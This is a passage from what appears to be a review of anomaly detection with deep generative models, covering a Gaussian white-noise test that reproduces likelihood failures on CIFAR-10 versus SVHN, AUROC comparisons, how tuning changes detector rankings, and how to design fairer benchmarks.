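*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) showed that a detector can separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN without having learned anything about animals or vehicles.

They fitted a single Gaussian to the pixel values of the normal images. This model contains only the average image and the covariance between each pair of values, so it cannot represent a horse. Its likelihood nevertheless fails on the same pairs as the likelihood of deep networks. They then used the same Gaussian in a different test, which works as follows:

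1. Go through the image value by value, predict each value from the earlier ones with a linear formula, and keep the error, rescaled to have a variance of 1.
2. Multiply each error by the error a fixed number of rows further down, and average the products to get the autocorrelation at that distance.
3. Square the autocorrelations at several distances, add them up and multiply by the number of values. A high total indicates an anomaly.

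The formula removes all linear correlation from normal images on average, so the errors resemble white noise. It is wrong for other images, so some correlation remains. In a 3,072-value image, white noise adds about 1 to the total at each distance, while a leftover correlation of 0.1 adds about 31.

The table gives AUROCs. The deep models are PixelCNN++ and, for TinyImageNet, a similar network called PixelSNAIL. The last row uses only CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10 classes.

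| Normal data | Anomalies | Deep model, likelihood | Gaussian, likelihood | Gaussian, white-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (part) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

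In the first six rows, the two likelihoods always fall on the same side of 0.5. Pixel correlations are therefore enough to produce the reversal without a deep network. They can also correct it, since the white-noise test reaches 0.95 on SVHN with the same Gaussian. A new detector may therefore reach 0.95 on this pair without having learned anything about what the pictures show.

The last row is harder because the two CIFAR sets have such similar textures. Likelihood hardly separates them, rather than ranking them in reverse. Shared classes cannot be the reason, because Wang and colleagues removed them. Correcting for complexity helps only a little on such a pair, because the two sets differ little in complexity.

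They got better results by encoding and rebuilding each image with a VAE, then applying the white-noise test to the reconstruction errors. This raised the AUROC on the CIFAR-100 classes to 0.84, which they take as evidence that VAEs can distinguish content even when their likelihoods cannot. But the advantage did not hold on artificial images. The normal images were blends of two kinds of object, and the anomalies were unblended images of either kind. The plain likelihood ranked first or tied for first on three of the four models they tried.

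A third experiment casts doubt on using these pairs to judge generative models, because a model that gives simple anomalies low likelihoods may be less accurate. Some energy-based models had given SVHN lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10. To test whether such results indicate better density estimation, Wang and colleagues treated a VAE as the true distribution and trained other models on 80,000 images drawn from it. They made anomalies by setting half of the VAE's code to zero, which tends to produce images with a higher true density than normal ones. An accurate model should therefore give these anomalies higher likelihoods than the normal data. PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model both did so on average, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less than the true density did.

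### Rankings that change with the test

The choice of data and the way researchers tune their detectors can also decide which detector ranks first. For *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020), Škvára, Franců and colleagues trained more than 1.3 million models on 40 tabular and six image datasets. They distinguish statistical anomalies, which lie where normal data is rare, from semantic anomalies, which differ from normal data only in the property that matters to the user. If the normal images show birds, mostly against the sky, a bird on grass is a statistical anomaly and an aeroplane in the sky is a semantic one.

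Each detector's settings were chosen in two ways, once with some known anomalies to check them against and once with only normal data. The detector with the best average rank differed in almost every case.

| Data | Best with known anomalies | Best with normal data only |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | One-class SVM | Distance to nearest neighbours |
| Images, statistical anomalies | Wasserstein autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder |
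| Images, semantic anomalies | Feature-matching GAN | Deep SVDD |

The GAN in the last row ranked first by a wide margin with known anomalies and last without them. Its best AUROC was only 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.74 on SVHN, with one class as normal data in each case. Many other differences in rank were within the noise. Škvára and colleagues estimate that they would need 51 more tabular datasets to confirm that the one-class SVM beats a VAE.

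This also affects how far the comparison with the 13 rival methods in the study by Kim, Phee and Yoon can be trusted. The one-class SVM came twelfth of 14 by AUROC in that study, which used one setting for all 47 tables, chosen from two kernels (functions that measure how similar two inputs are). Škvára and colleagues tuned the SVM for each table and included a third kernel, which was best on 23 of their 40 tables. When they fixed the SVM's settings at common values, its average rank worsened from 2.9 to 8.1. The flow's lead over the SVM may owe much to how the SVM was tuned, although that does not change how rarely the flow's own ranking reverses.

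Škvára and colleagues also left the hardest anomalies out of most of their tables because they did not consider them clearly distinct from normal data. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it favours any score based on density.

### Designing a sound test

A sound test would run each pair of datasets in both directions, with each dataset serving once as the normal data and once as the anomalies, as Finke and colleagues recommended for particle jets. It would also report the two results separately, because a model can have an AUROC of 1 in one direction and 0.5 in the other.

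The test should include anomalies as complex as the normal data. One could pair each normal image with an anomaly of nearly equal compressed size and measure how often the anomaly gets the higher anomaly score. Ranking by file size would then do no better than chance. Compressors rank the complexity of images differently, so the sizes should match under more than one compressor. The EEG recordings with shuffled channels come close to this design, as do the upside-down photographs that Choi and Jang used.

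Tests should include matched anomalies as well as simple ones, because some real faults, such as blank camera frames, are simple. Wang and colleagues point out that low-level differences between X-ray images from different hospitals can mislead a diagnostic model, so a test that removed all such differences would miss this risk.

The model must not have been trained on the normal images used in the test. Schirrmeister and colleagues faulted the published results for the compression score on this point. Researchers should not use the test anomalies to choose settings, and if they use other known anomalies, they should report how many.
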